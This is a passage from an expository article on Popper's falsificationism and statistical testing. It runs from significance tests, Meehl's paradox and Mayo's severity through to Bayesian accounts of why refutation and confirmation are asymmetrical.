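He also saw that unrestricted use of probability would let people explain anything. If particles moved entirely at random, there would be a tiny chance that they would all move for a while as the law of gravity requires. Over a long enough time, such a period is almost certain to occur. Someone could then claim that we are living in such a period and that gravity is only chance, and no observation could refute the claim.

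### Popper's rule about extreme improbability

Popper's solution was another rule of method, that scientists should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. In practice they treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the theory ruled them out. Popper accepted that improbable things happen. The molecules of a small volume of gas might briefly crowd into one corner, but he did not count this as a physical effect because nobody could make it happen again. If a coin gives 20 heads today and 20 more tomorrow, the hypothesis that it is fair is much harder to defend than after the first 20, because a fair coin would do this about once in a trillion attempts.

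The rule does not specify how improbable is too improbable. Popper replied that for very large samples the choice hardly matters. Suppose a scientist tosses a coin a million times and rejects fairness if the proportion of heads is so far from half that a fair coin would produce such a result only once in 1,000 attempts. The accepted range is then 49.84% to 50.16%. With a limit of one in a million, it is 49.76% to 50.24%. For a gas with 10²⁰ molecules, the same change of limit would move the boundaries by less than a hundred-millionth of a percentage point, which no instrument could detect.

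The choice of limit matters much more in small samples. If a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses, a scientist whose limit is one in 1,000 rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but a scientist whose limit is one in a million does not. Popper's answer therefore works for the physics of gases but not for a trial with 100 patients. He later conceded that cases other than his extreme one need "very subtle statistical methods".

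### From Gillies's rule to the tests of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson

Another difficulty with the rule is that every exact outcome is improbable in a large sample. D'Agostini (2004) notes in *From Observations to Hypotheses* that the probability of exactly 500,000 heads in a million tosses of a fair coin is only about 0.0008, even though no outcome fits a fair coin better.

The British philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a remedy in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (1971), which Popper welcomed as a most important contribution. Before the experiment, scientists choose a set of outcomes that will count as refuting the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the set must have a low total probability, for instance below 5%, and each outcome in it must be much less probable than the most probable outcome. In a million tosses of a fair coin, exactly 500,000 heads is the most probable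 outcome, so it cannot be in the set. A result of 502,000 heads can be included because it is about 3,000 times less probable, and a fair coin lands at least that far from half only about six times in 100,000 such experiments.

Gillies's rule resembles the significance test, which the British statistician R. A. Fisher had popularised in the 1920s. The researcher states a *null hypothesis*, often that there is no difference or no effect, and calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from its prediction as the actual one. *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* (Mayo and Cox, 2006) describes this reasoning as a statistical version of *modus tollens*. It adds that when the p-value is small, either the null hypothesis is false, the assumptions behind the calculation are wrong, or an unusual accident has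 happened. The possibility of wrong assumptions is Duhem's problem again. For example, the tosses may not have been independent.

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that a low probability under the null hypothesis is not enough to determine which outcomes should count against it. A fair coin has only a 2.5% chance of landing heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 tosses, so a test that rejected fairness on this result alone would wrongly reject it less than 5% of the time. Neyman and the British statistician Egon Pearson required researchers to state an alternative hypothesis and, among the sets of outcomes that are equally improbable under the null hypothesis, choose the one most probable under the alternative. If the alternative is that the coin favours heads, they should reject fairness when there are many heads.

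Such a test can err by rejecting a true null hypothesis or by failing to reject a false one. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 100 times and rejects the hypothesis that it is fair if there are 59 heads or more. A fair coin gives this result about 4% of the time, and a coin with a 60% chance of heads gives it about 62% of the time. The 62% is the test's *power* against that alternative. Because the test would miss such a coin 38% of the time, failing to reject the hypothesis is weak evidence that the coin is fair. Neyman said it would be "dangerous" to treat a failure to reject as confirmation when the test had little chance of detecting an important discrepancy.

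Gillies thought that Neyman and Pearson limited the alternatives artificially. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) adds that usually no single set of outcomes is best against every alternative, and doubts that any rule for rejection can be free of arbitrariness. It proposes asking which hypotheses are falsifiable in principle. A hypothesis qualifies if, for any error rate above zero, some test wrongly rejects it no more often than that and, if it is false, becomes ever more certain to reject it as the sample grows. The hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair qualifies, but the hypothesis that it is not exactly fair does not, because the bias might be too small for any given sample to show.

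D'Agostini thinks that the whole approach rests on a mistake, because the improbable and the impossible "differ in quality, not just in quantity". Winning the lottery honestly is practically impossible, but we don't conclude that every winner cheated. A result that is impossible under a hypothesis refutes it whatever the alternatives are, but an improbable result counts against it only if some alternative makes the result more probable, and how far it should change our minds depends on how plausible that alternative was. This is a good objection to treating one improbable result as a refutation, but a much weaker objection to Popper's demand for reproducible effects, since most people would suspect someone who won the lottery five times.

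### Meehl's paradox

The American psychologist Paul Meehl thought that researchers in his field were using significance tests in a way that made it easier for theories to pass as research methods improved. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he contrasted this with physics, where better measurement makes it harder for a theory to pass.

A physical theory typically predicts a number. Suppose a theory predicts that a quantity is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and it passes the test if the measurement is within two standard errors of 50. (The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate.) If the standard error is 5, the measurement must fall between 40 and 60, and a false theory whose prediction was picked at random from the scale has about a 20% chance of passing. If the standard error is 0.5, the chance is about 2%.

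Psychological theories often predict only a direction, for example that girls will score higher than boys on some test. The researcher tests the null hypothesis that girls do not score higher, and counts its rejection as support for the theory. Meehl argued that the hypothesis of *exactly* no difference is almost always false. His example compared how quickly schoolchildren name colours, grouped by their fathers' religion. The two seem unrelated, but religion is related to social class, and social class to vocabulary and to how keen children are to do well at school, so the groups will differ at least slightly.

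Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota. Of the 990 possible pairs among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, 91% were significantly related. If the variables had been unrelated, tests at the 5% level would have found only about 50 significant relationships.

If some difference nearly always exists, a large enough study will find it, and a worthless theory has an even chance of predicting its direction. Suppose the real difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, equally likely to favour either group. The table compares the chances that a worthless theory passes. The more precise psychological study has 5,000 people in each group instead of 50.

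| Kind of prediction | Rough measurement | Ten times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 20% | 2% |
| Direction of a difference | 7% | 50% |

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a success supports a theory. Suppose that if the psychological theory is true, the difference is half a standard deviation. A true theory then passes the small study 80% of the time, so a success favours it over a worthless theory by about 11 to 1. In the large study a true theory is almost certain to pass, but the ratio is only about 2 to 1. The larger study still contains more information, because it could easily distinguish a difference of half a standard deviation from a tenth of one. Researchers discard that information when they report only that the difference was significant and in the predicted direction.

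### Refuting a hypothesis that nobody believes

Significance testing resembles Popper's method in that it aims to reject a hypothesis, but the American statistician Andrew Gelman argues that people often use it to confirm a theory. In *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*, he describes researchers who believe one hypothesis, for instance that the menstrual cycle influences how women dress. They test another, that there is no relation between the two, and when the data reject it they take this as support for their own. This is affirming the consequent, because their theory implies a difference and they infer the theory from the difference. The data refute only the hypothesis of no difference, which the researchers never believed. If the data had not rejected it, they could have blamed a small sample and kept their theory. Gelman notes that when other people fail to replicate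 such findings, the original researchers usually explain why their theory has survived.

In a published exchange with Gelman, Mayo blamed the misuse of significance tests. In her view, the researchers assume that they would not have found a significant result if their theory were false. She agreed that this assumption is often wrong, but said it can be reasonable, as when patients who take an Ebola drug survive more often than others. That seems right if the trial assigned the patients at random, because "the drug works" then means little more than that the difference is real. A theory about the unconscious mind goes far beyond the existence of a difference, and many rival theories also predict one.

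Gelman does not think looking for confirmation is always bad. A new idea may be too vague to refute, and it can make sense to begin by ruling out other explanations. But he wants researchers who like an idea to make it precise enough to refute.

### Mayo's measure of severity

The power of a test, as Neyman and Pearson defined it, can be calculated before an experiment, but Mayo also wanted to use the result. She holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. Mayo and Spanos (2006) distinguish this use of probability, which describes how often a method leads to error, from its use to measure how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis.

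Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 2 units, with a standard error of 1. The severity with which the claim "the true mean exceeds 1" has passed is the probability of observing a mean below 2 if the true mean were exactly 1, the hardest case to distinguish from the claim. A bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1 has 84% of its area below 2, so the severity is 0.84.

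| Claim about the true mean | Severity |
|---|---|
| Exceeds 0 | 0.98 |
| Exceeds 1 | 0.84 |
| Exceeds 2 | 0.50 |
| Exceeds 3 | 0.16 |

The trial is therefore good evidence that the drug has some effect, but poor evidence that it lowers blood pressure by more than 2 units. Reporting severity helps with Meehl's problem because readers can see when an effect is real but tiny. If a huge study finds a mean of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, the claim "exceeds 0" passes with severity above 0.99, but "exceeds 0.05" passes with severity of only 0.02.

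Severity also depends on how the researchers arrived at the result they reported. Suppose they measured 20 unrelated outcomes and reported only the one with the largest effect. If the drug does nothing, the chance that all 20 means stay below 2 is about 0.63, so "exceeds 0" has passed with severity 0.63 instead of 0.98. Popper said that no formula could capture whether a test was a sincere attempt at refutation. Mayo, in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2020), sees some insight in this, because a logic based only on the hypothesis and the data leaves out how people searched for them.

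Bayesians can deal with the 20 outcomes by using all the results. The disagreement is over other cases, such as a coin that lands heads 9 times in 12 tosses. If the researcher planned 12 tosses, a fair coin would give at least 9 heads with probability 0.073. If the researcher planned to stop at the third tail, a fair coin would take at least 12 tosses with probability 0.033. Only the second plan gives a significant result at the 5% level. Yet the likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses about the coin is the same under both plans, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion. D'Agostini thinks it absurd for a conclusion to depend on results that did not happen. Mayo thinks it must, because those results determine how easily the method could have misled us.

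*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* points out that an exact hypothesis, such as "this coin is exactly fair", can never pass a severe test, because a very slightly biased coin would produce equally favourable results. Mayo's measure of severity therefore suits claims about ranges, such as "the chance of heads is between 49% and 51%".

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies Mayo's idea to software that predicts which applicants will succeed in a course. Such software may instead be predicting gender or race, because past admissions decisions were biased. The test assumes that the software predicts gender, for example, at least as well as it predicts success, and the software passes only if the data reject this assumption. In one admissions example, the software passed for gender but not for race. Failing the test doesn't prove that the software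 is predicting race, since the test may have failed to detect that it predicts success better.

### Gelman and Shalizi on testing Bayesian models

If a Bayesian starts with no preference among the possible values of the true mean, the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1 and 2 also come out as 0.98, 0.84 and 0.50. Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that Bayesians still need refutation. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the models that a researcher has already considered. If all of them are wrong, which Gelman and Shalizi think is usually so, one will still come out as the most probable, however badly it fits.

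Some statisticians use Bayes' rule to fit a model and then try to refute it by checking whether it could plausibly have produced the data. Suppose a coin gives 10 heads followed by 10 tails. The model assumes that the tosses are independent and that the chance of heads is unknown, with every value equally probable beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives a range of likely values centred on one half, which shows no sign of a problem. But if we simulate new sets of 20 tosses from the fitted model, only about 1 set in 1,900 has as few switches between heads and tails as the real data, which had one. The researcher should doubt that the tosses were independent, and might try a model in which each toss depends on the one before.

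Gelman and Shalizi placed this kind of checking "firmly in the long hypothetico-deductive tradition" that includes Popper. Unlike the significance tests that Gelman criticises, it tests the model the researcher wants to use. The checks are lenient, however, because the researcher has fitted the model to the same data. The researcher also has to choose which feature to check, and someone who counted only the heads would have found nothing wrong.

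### How often published hypotheses succeed

If psychologists were really putting their hypotheses at risk, one would expect many of those hypotheses to fail. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared 152 randomly chosen psychology articles with all 71 *Registered Reports* that psychologists had published by November 2018. In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish it before anyone knows the results. The data supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

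Publication bias, the tendency to publish successes and not failures, is an obvious explanation, but it could account for the whole gap only if it were extreme. Suppose that 44 of every 100 studies succeed and all 44 are published. For successes to make up 96% of published studies, only about 2 of the 56 failures can be published. Researchers may instead have turned failures into successes by trying several analyses or by choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data.

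The two groups of articles also differed in ways unrelated to bias. Forty-one of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because somebody doubted them, and 39% of these succeeded. Of the other 30, 50% succeeded, still far below 96%. Psychologists may also choose Registered Reports for their riskier ideas. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gap is due to bias, or which of the published findings are false.

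Still, the 96% is not believable as a record of honest tests. Even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed an average power of 96% to produce that figure. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) estimates from earlier surveys that typical power in social psychology was about 35%.

### Prior odds and the reliability of significant results

Pollanen argues that even honest researchers can produce many false findings if few of the hypotheses they test are true. He uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the likelihood ratio of a significant result. This ratio is the power divided by the false-positive rate, so it is 7 for a study with 35% power and the usual 5% false-positive rate. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the odds are 1 to 9 before the study and 7 to 9 after a significant result, so only about 44% of significant findings are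 true.

Larger samples help only up to a point. Power cannot exceed 100%, so at the 5% level the ratio cannot exceed 20. The odds are then at most 20 to 9, which means that at most 69% of significant findings are true. The limit is 95% if half the hypotheses are true and 17% if one in 100 is true. These limits apply only when researchers reduce their data to "significant" or "not significant". A study that reports the full data can provide much stronger evidence, as in the comparison of small and large differences above.

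Selective reporting makes significant findings less reliable. With 80% power, the ratio is 16, and 64% of significant findings are true. If researchers try several analyses and report one that gives a significant result, raising the real false-positive rate from 5% to 20%, the ratio falls to 4 and the proportion to 31%. Committing to one analysis in advance restores the ratio of 16 but does not make the original hypotheses more plausible.

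In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies and found significant results in the original direction in 36%. Pollanen's figures imply almost exactly this rate if the repeat studies had 75% power. Popper would have given this agreement little weight, because Pollanen chose one in ten as a plausible value for something nobody can observe directly, and he grants that other combinations fit equally well.

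If only a tenth of the hypotheses in the Registered Reports were true, at most 14.5% would have succeeded, even with perfect power, unless the researchers had still found ways to inflate their false positives. But 44% succeeded, which implies that about half were true if power was 80%. The psychologists who wrote Registered Reports may have tested more plausible hypotheses than their colleagues did. Meehl's argument suggests that their theories may instead have been worthless, since "true" here means only that the difference lies in the predicted direction, and a worthless theory can predict the right direction half the time.

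Pollanen's main remedies are a stricter threshold and independent replication. Geneticists who search the whole genome for links with disease use a false-positive rate of 5 in 100 million instead of 5%, so their significant findings are reliable even though very few of the links they test are real. If two independent studies each have a likelihood ratio of 16, significant results in both have a combined ratio of 256, which raises the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to about 97%.

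The multiplication fails if the studies share a flaw. Suppose that health-conscious people both take a vitamin and exercise more, and that researchers cannot measure the exercise. The vitamin will seem to prevent heart disease even if it does nothing. A larger survey will be more likely to find this false effect, and in the limit a significant result is equally probable whether or not the vitamin works. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and repeating the survey in the same way adds no evidence.

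## Whether confirmation and refutation are symmetrical

A significant result in a drug trial counts against "the drug does nothing" and therefore in favour of "the drug does something". Because of examples like this, some philosophers think Popper's contrast between refuting and verifying is only a matter of words, whereas Popper thought it an obvious fact of logic. Their dispute mixes several questions: whether the two procedures have the same logic, whether either can give certainty, whether evidence moves belief further in one direction than in the other, and whether scientists who look for refutations do anything different from those who look for support.

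### Refuting a statement verifies its negation

Refuting "All swans are white" also verifies "There is a swan that is not white". The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a simpler example in a 2002 review of books by and about Popper for The New York Review of Books. If he looks next door and Jones is not there, he refutes "Jones is in the next room" and verifies "Jones is not in the next room" with the same look. A reason to reject a statement is always a reason to accept its negation, so McGinn thought it perverse to describe knowledge as if people only rejected statements.

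Popper had already answered an argument of this kind in *Realism and the Aim of Science*. His imagined critic says that "There is a perpetual motion machine" would be hard to verify, because one might have to search the whole world and watch each candidate indefinitely, and that the law that there are no such machines would be exactly as hard to refute. The critic concludes that it is pointless to call the law scientific on the ground that observation can refute it, and the existential statement metaphysical on the ground that observation can only verify it.

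Popper accepted the critic's premises as "trivially true" but denied that the conclusion follows. He called an isolated existential statement metaphysical because no observation could refute it, not because it was hard to verify. He compared refutable and verifiable statements to positive and negative numbers. Every positive number has a negative counterpart, but only the positive ones have real square roots. Similarly, every refutable statement has a verifiable negation, but the laws of nature are all refutable statements.

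He added that universal statements are stronger. "Everything on this pond is white" implies "That thing on the pond is white", which implies "Something on this pond is white", and neither implication works in reverse. This does not quite answer the objection, because the critic was comparing "All swans are white" with its negation, "There is a swan that is not white", and neither implies the other.

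Popper's point about explanation is better. The law "All swans are white", together with "This bird is a swan", implies that the bird is white, so it can explain the bird's colour. The negation of the law implies nothing about the colour of any particular bird. Existential statements can help explain things only in combination with laws, as "There is an unseen planet" did with Newton's laws in the case of Uranus. Scientists who want explanations therefore have to propose laws, which observation can refute but not verify. A zoologist who only wanted to list the kinds of animal that exist would instead need existential statements, which observation can verify but not refute.

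### Statements that observation can neither verify nor refute

Some statements combine "every" with "there is". The last two statements in the table have "No" in both middle columns. Negating a statement swaps its answers in those columns, so their negations also have "No" in both.

| Statement | Could observation verify it? | Could observation refute it? | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All swans are white | No | Yes | There is a swan that is not white |
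| There is a black swan | Yes | No | No swan is black |
| Every event has a cause | No | No | Some event has no cause |
| Some substance turns every base metal into gold | No | No | Every substance fails on some base metal |

Popper took "Every event has a cause" to mean that for every event there is a law and an earlier event from which someone could have predicted it. Nobody can verify this, because there are too many events. Nobody can refute it either. If scientists fail to find the cause of an event, they may have been incompetent, the cause may be well hidden, or there may be none, and the statement gives no way to tell which. The same problem arises with the alchemists' claim that there is a philosopher's stone, a substance that turns any base metal into gold. Someone would have to try a substance on every piece of base metal to verify that it is the stone, and would have to try every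 substance to refute the claim that the stone exists.

A claim that something exists can become refutable if the search for it is limited. "Every substance has a solvent" cannot be refuted, because an untried liquid might always work. But a single substance that resisted all ten liquids would refute "Every substance dissolves in one of these ten liquids."

Popper used two conjectures about prime numbers to show that a statement's wording does not settle whether it is testable. For this purpose, he treated the numbers as objects that one can inspect one at a time.

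- Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Any given even number has only finitely many pairs to try, so a counterexample would refute the conjecture.
- The twin-prime conjecture is that pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, never run out. No inspection can refute it, because however far one has searched without finding another pair, there may be one further on.

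He then rewrote both conjectures in the same form. Goldbach's conjecture becomes "For every *x* there is a *y* such that *x* + *y* and (2 + *x*) − *y* are both prime". Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the twin-prime conjecture. The two statements use the same ideas and the same grammar, yet inspection could refute only the first.

Background knowledge can change whether a hypothesis is refutable. Suppose somebody proved that after each pair of twin primes, the next pair, if there is one, starts at less than double the start of the previous one. Then a long enough gap would refute the twin-prime conjecture, which was irrefutable before the proof.

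A falsifiable claim can have an unfalsifiable negation, which is awkward if falsifiability is the criterion of what counts as science. Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* gives the example "All electrons have spin one half". This is falsifiable, but a physicist who wonders whether it is false is considering "Some electron does not have spin one half", which is not falsifiable. A falsifiable claim can also imply an unfalsifiable one. The hypothesis that Vulcan has a certain mass and orbit was falsifiable, but it implied that Newton's theory can account for Mercury's motion *somehow*, which is not falsifiable because it leaves open how.

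Popper replied to such objections that his criterion applies to whole theoretical systems, so an existential statement counts as scientific when it belongs to a testable system, as the claim about hafnium did. This answers Norton's examples, but it also lets in any untestable claim that someone attaches to a testable theory. Popper accepted that scientific theories contain such untestable elements, and thought the theories improve when scientists remove one. He also denied that any routine method could find them. The boundary between science and the rest is therefore less sharp than it appears in the table.

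### Whether uncertain observations remove the difference

Each "Yes" in the table assumes that observers' reports are true. Carnap thought that laws and reports about particular things differ only in how far observation can settle them. He treated refutation as a matter of degree, like confirmation, and proposed calling a sentence disconfirmed to the degree that its negation is confirmed. On this view, strong evidence for "This swan is black" is equally strong evidence against "All swans are white", and neither confirmation nor refutation is ever complete. Reichenbach made a similar objection to Popper's book in 1935. According to Norton, he argued that no observation is certain, so a refutation is only as probable as the observation behind it.

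McGinn argued that Popper relied on induction without admitting it. In his view, people recognize a swan by generalizations about necks, feathers and calls, so a report of a swan goes beyond what they see, and they must verify it before they can use it to refute anything. Popper could call the report another conjecture, but McGinn said that this would leave only two conjectures that contradict each other. Miller and Lieberson debated, among other issues, Lieberson's question of why anyone should reject induction for being inconclusive and then celebrate refutation, which is inconclusive too.

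Popper answered by separating doubts about whether reports are true from the question of what they imply. If a planet is farther from the Sun now than it was a month ago, then not all planets move in circles centred on the Sun. But reports of white swans do not entail that all swans are white, even if the reports are known to be true. Doubt about reports therefore makes refutation uncertain, but a law could not be verified even without that doubt.

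He also argued that anyone who accepts any observation report must reject some theory, because every such report contradicts some theory. Accepting a report never obliges anyone to accept a theory. *Falsificationism Unfalsified*, a defence of Popper against a critic named Callahan, attributes the asymmetry to observers being finite. They might see a non-white swan (though they could be mistaken about it), but they could never see all swans.

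This is correct as a point about logic, but many predictions also depend on auxiliary hypotheses. Some of these are laws, and when a theory's predictions depend on them, the asymmetry holds only for the whole system of assumptions. The logical point still doesn't give scientists a reason to believe a report of a black swan rather than the law it contradicts, so an account of refutation must explain how evidence supports statements about particular things.

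McGinn's other objection is that refutation relies on induction. If two chemicals fail to react as a theory predicts, chemists assume by induction that they will fail again. If the reaction started to occur in later trials, they would conclude that something had gone wrong in the first. Strictly, a law for all times is false if the reaction truly failed once, even if it never fails again. But repetition helps to show that the failure was genuine, which is why Popper himself asked for a reproducible effect. McGinn is therefore right that refutation involves induction in practice, when scientists decide whether to believe the result.

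People also use induction when they decide what to do after a refutation. "All swans are white" is false, but someone betting on the colour of the next swan in an English park should still bet on white. Expecting a refuted theory to fail next time means reasoning from past cases to future ones, just as expecting a successful theory to succeed does.

### How far a test moves belief

When people express their beliefs as probabilities, confirming a theory disconfirms its negation by the same amount. If the theory's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.53, its negation's falls from 0.5 to 0.47. This gives Carnap's definition a numerical form.

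Probability theory also requires that people's present degree of belief equal the average of the degrees of belief they might hold after a test, each weighted by its probability. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for this fact. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it "conservation of expected evidence", and his essay of that name illustrates it with an account by Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century German Jesuit who heard the confessions of people accused of witchcraft. Accusers took a woman's flight as proof of her guilt, but if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from leaving. If her flight made guilt more probable, her staying had to make it less probable, so accusers who counted both as signs of guilt could not have learned anything from waiting to see what she did.

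Suppose someone gives a theory a probability of 0.5, and a particular result is sure to occur if the theory is true. The table compares a safe prediction, which would probably come true even if the theory were false, with a risky one.

| Chance of the result if the theory is false | Chance of success overall | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0 |
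| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.95 | 0 |

The average belief after the test is 0.5 in both rows. For the safe prediction, 0.95 × 0.526 is 0.5, and the failures add nothing because belief falls to zero. A large chance of a small rise balances a small chance of a large fall. For the risky prediction, the rise after success is almost as large as the fall after failure. Confirmation and refutation therefore differ greatly in how much they change belief when the prediction is safe, but only slightly when it is risky.

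Another symmetry holds for anyone who starts by giving the theory a probability of 0.5. On average, a test brings that person equally close to the truth whether the theory is true or false. If the theory is true, the risky test always succeeds, and the person's probability for the theory rises to 0.95. If the theory is false, the test fails 95% of the time, and the person becomes certain that it is false. In the other 5% of cases the test succeeds by luck, and the person gives only about 0.05 to the theory's being false. The average probability given to the truth is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.05, which is again about 0.95. The same calculation for the safe test gives 0.53 in both cases. The person's belief moves toward the truth in steady steps if the theory is true, and in rare large jumps if the theory is false and the test is safe.

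### Popper's rule as a special case of Bayes' rule

In *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, Yudkowsky claims that Popper's doctrine that observation can definitely falsify theories but never definitely confirm them is a special case of Bayes' rule. He argues that a theorist can make one probability in the likelihood ratio, that of the result if the theory is true, as close to 1 as he likes by making a definite prediction. If the result then fails to occur, that counts strongly against the theory. But the theorist cannot control the other probability, that of the result if the theory is false, because other theories may predict the same thing. A success would be conclusive only if this probability were close to zero, and nobody can check all the possible alternatives. Newton's theory had an enormous number of successes before people found that Einstein's theory predicted practically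 the same results in all those cases.

The swan example shows where the asymmetry comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence in a Bayesian account supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. "All swans are white" has many competitors. Seeing 1,000 white swans picked at random is about 23,000 times less probable if 1% of swans are black than if none are, so it practically eliminates that competitor. But it is only about 0.1% less probable if one swan in a million is black. However many white swans people observe, some competitors will be close enough to the law to survive, whereas a single black swan eliminates the law.

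If the list of possibilities were short and complete, the asymmetry would disappear. A detective who knows that one of three people took the money can verify that the third did it by clearing the other two. Duhem pointed out, in discussing crucial experiments, that physicists never have such a list.

On a strict Bayesian view, verification and falsification are both impossible in the strict sense. Observers can always be mistaken, so no result should have a probability of exactly 0 on any theory, and no theory can reach a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For laws, however, it is much easier to get close to 0 than close to 1. Getting close to 0 takes one result that the theory makes very improbable and some plausible rival does not, whereas getting close to 1 requires ruling out every rival, including those nobody has thought of. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* accordingly describes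 the acceptance of a theory as "always provisional" and its rejection as "pretty permanent".

Followers of Popper's general philosophy, which they call critical rationalism, disputed Yudkowsky's account in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, a 2011 discussion on the internet forum LessWrong. One of them complained that Yudkowsky had repeated a legend about Popper that Popper had often denied. The participant explained that Popper's asymmetry concerned universal theories and reverses for their negations. One observation can confirm "At least one swan is not white", but no number of observations can refute it. The correction is fair, and Yudkowsky's argument needs the same restriction, because for "There is a black swan" the second probability in the likelihood ratio is close to zero when a black swan appears.

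An opponent replied that the black swan might be a painted swan or a black goose, or that the observer might have gone temporarily insane. The opponent concluded that one could at best be 99.99…% sure of having seen a black swan, so falsification is also a matter of probability. The critical rationalist agreed that knowledge is uncertain but denied that uncertainty must be expressed as probabilities, and asked how anyone could work out the probability of having gone insane, the probability that this estimate is right, and so on. The opponent suggested looking at how often people with a similar medical history go insane, and argued that the doubts get smaller at each step, so the corrections settle on a stable value.

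The critical rationalist answered that infinitely many probabilities below 1 multiply to something infinitesimal. This holds if every step is 99% certain, but not in general, since 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on never falls below 0.89. The opponent's claim therefore stands if the doubts shrink fast enough, though he had not shown that they do. The critical rationalist's own guesses were a 0.00001% chance of insanity, a 50% chance that this figure was badly wrong, and 5% confidence in the 50%. Nobody has good numbers for such things, but someone deciding whether to trust a report has to judge, at least roughly, how likely it is to be mistaken. Popper's followers make that judgment too when they decide whether to check a report again.

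### One report of a black swan

How much a report of a black swan counts against the law that all swans are white depends on how often such reports are mistaken. Suppose that 1 report in 1,000 gives the wrong colour, whatever the swan's actual colour, and that the rival hypothesis is that 1% of swans are black.

- If the law is true, a report of a black swan must be a mistake, which has a probability of 0.001.
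- If 1% of swans are black, the probability is 0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011.

A report of a black swan multiplies the odds against the law by about 11. A report of a white swan has a probability of 0.999 if the law is true and 0.989 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds on the law by only about 1.01. About 240 reports of white swans would cancel one report of a black swan. Confirmation and refutation are still asymmetrical, but the difference is one of degree and depends on the rival hypothesis.

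| Share of black swans on the rival hypothesis | Effect of one report of a black swan | Reports of white swans that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 to 1 against the law | About 9 |
| 1% | 11 to 1 against the law | About 240 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 to 1 against the law | About 950 |

In the first row, a few white swans are good evidence for the law. In the last row, a report of a black swan is poor evidence against it, because even if the law were false, black swans would be so rare that nearly all reports of them would be mistakes.

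A contrary report can count much more heavily against the law, however, if a second person examines the same bird. If the two observers' mistakes are independent, the chance that both wrongly call a white swan black is one in a million. Two reports that the same swan is black then favor the rival hypothesis that 1% of swans are black over the law by about 10,000 to 1. Examining a white swan a second time adds almost no support for the law, since the bird's color was never in much doubt. Scientists can therefore strengthen a refutation by repeating a single observation, but support for a law has to come from new cases.

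If one swan in 100,000 is painted well enough to fool everybody, even independent observers cannot push the odds beyond about 1,000 to 1, however many there are. Improving the odds further requires testing the feathers for paint.

Scientists have weighed contrary reports in much this way. In the 1920s the American physicist Dayton Miller reported detecting an ether wind flowing past the Earth, which would have contradicted relativity. Norton quotes Einstein as saying there was almost no probability that Miller was right. Einstein gave technical reasons, and advised readers who liked to bet to wager that Miller's experiments were faulty or had nothing to do with an ether wind. Physicists who re-analysed the data in 1955 attributed the effect to chance variation and temperature differences. In terms of the calculation above, Einstein judged a mistake far more probable than an ether wind, though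 on the simplest reading of Popper he was protecting his theory from refutation.

### Seeking support and seeking refutations

Popper described the remaining difference as one of attitude. In his account, a verificationist thinks that science would ideally consist of all true statements, so he collects any statement that observation can verify or make probable. A falsificationist proposes daring explanations that may easily be false and looks for faults in them. The falsificationist accepts "There is a black swan" as part of science if an accepted report entails it, but is interested in it only because it refutes a law.

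When it comes to choosing experiments, the two attitudes conflict less than this suggests. Because the average belief after a test equals the belief before it, the following always holds:

(probability that the theory is true) × (average rise in belief if it is true) = (probability that it is false) × (average fall in belief if it is false)

If a theory has a probability of 0.1, testing the risky prediction in the earlier table raises belief in it by 0.59 on average if it is true and lowers belief by 0.066 on average if it is false. For the safe prediction, the average rise is 0.01 and the average fall is 0.001. Apart from rounding, the rise is nine times the fall in each case, because the theory is nine times as likely to be false as true. So the test with the larger rise also has the larger fall. Someone who hopes the theory is true and wants as much support for it as possible should choose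 the same experiment as someone who hopes it is false and wants to do it as much damage as possible.

Popper condemned habits that break the link between confirmation and possible refutation. An astrologer who collects only successes, or explains every failure away, is not running tests that could lower belief in astrology, so the results should not raise it either. People can fall into these habits without intending to, and psychologists have run experiments on which tests people choose. But the fault lies in ignoring possible failures, and a scientist can honestly seek support for a theory without doing that.

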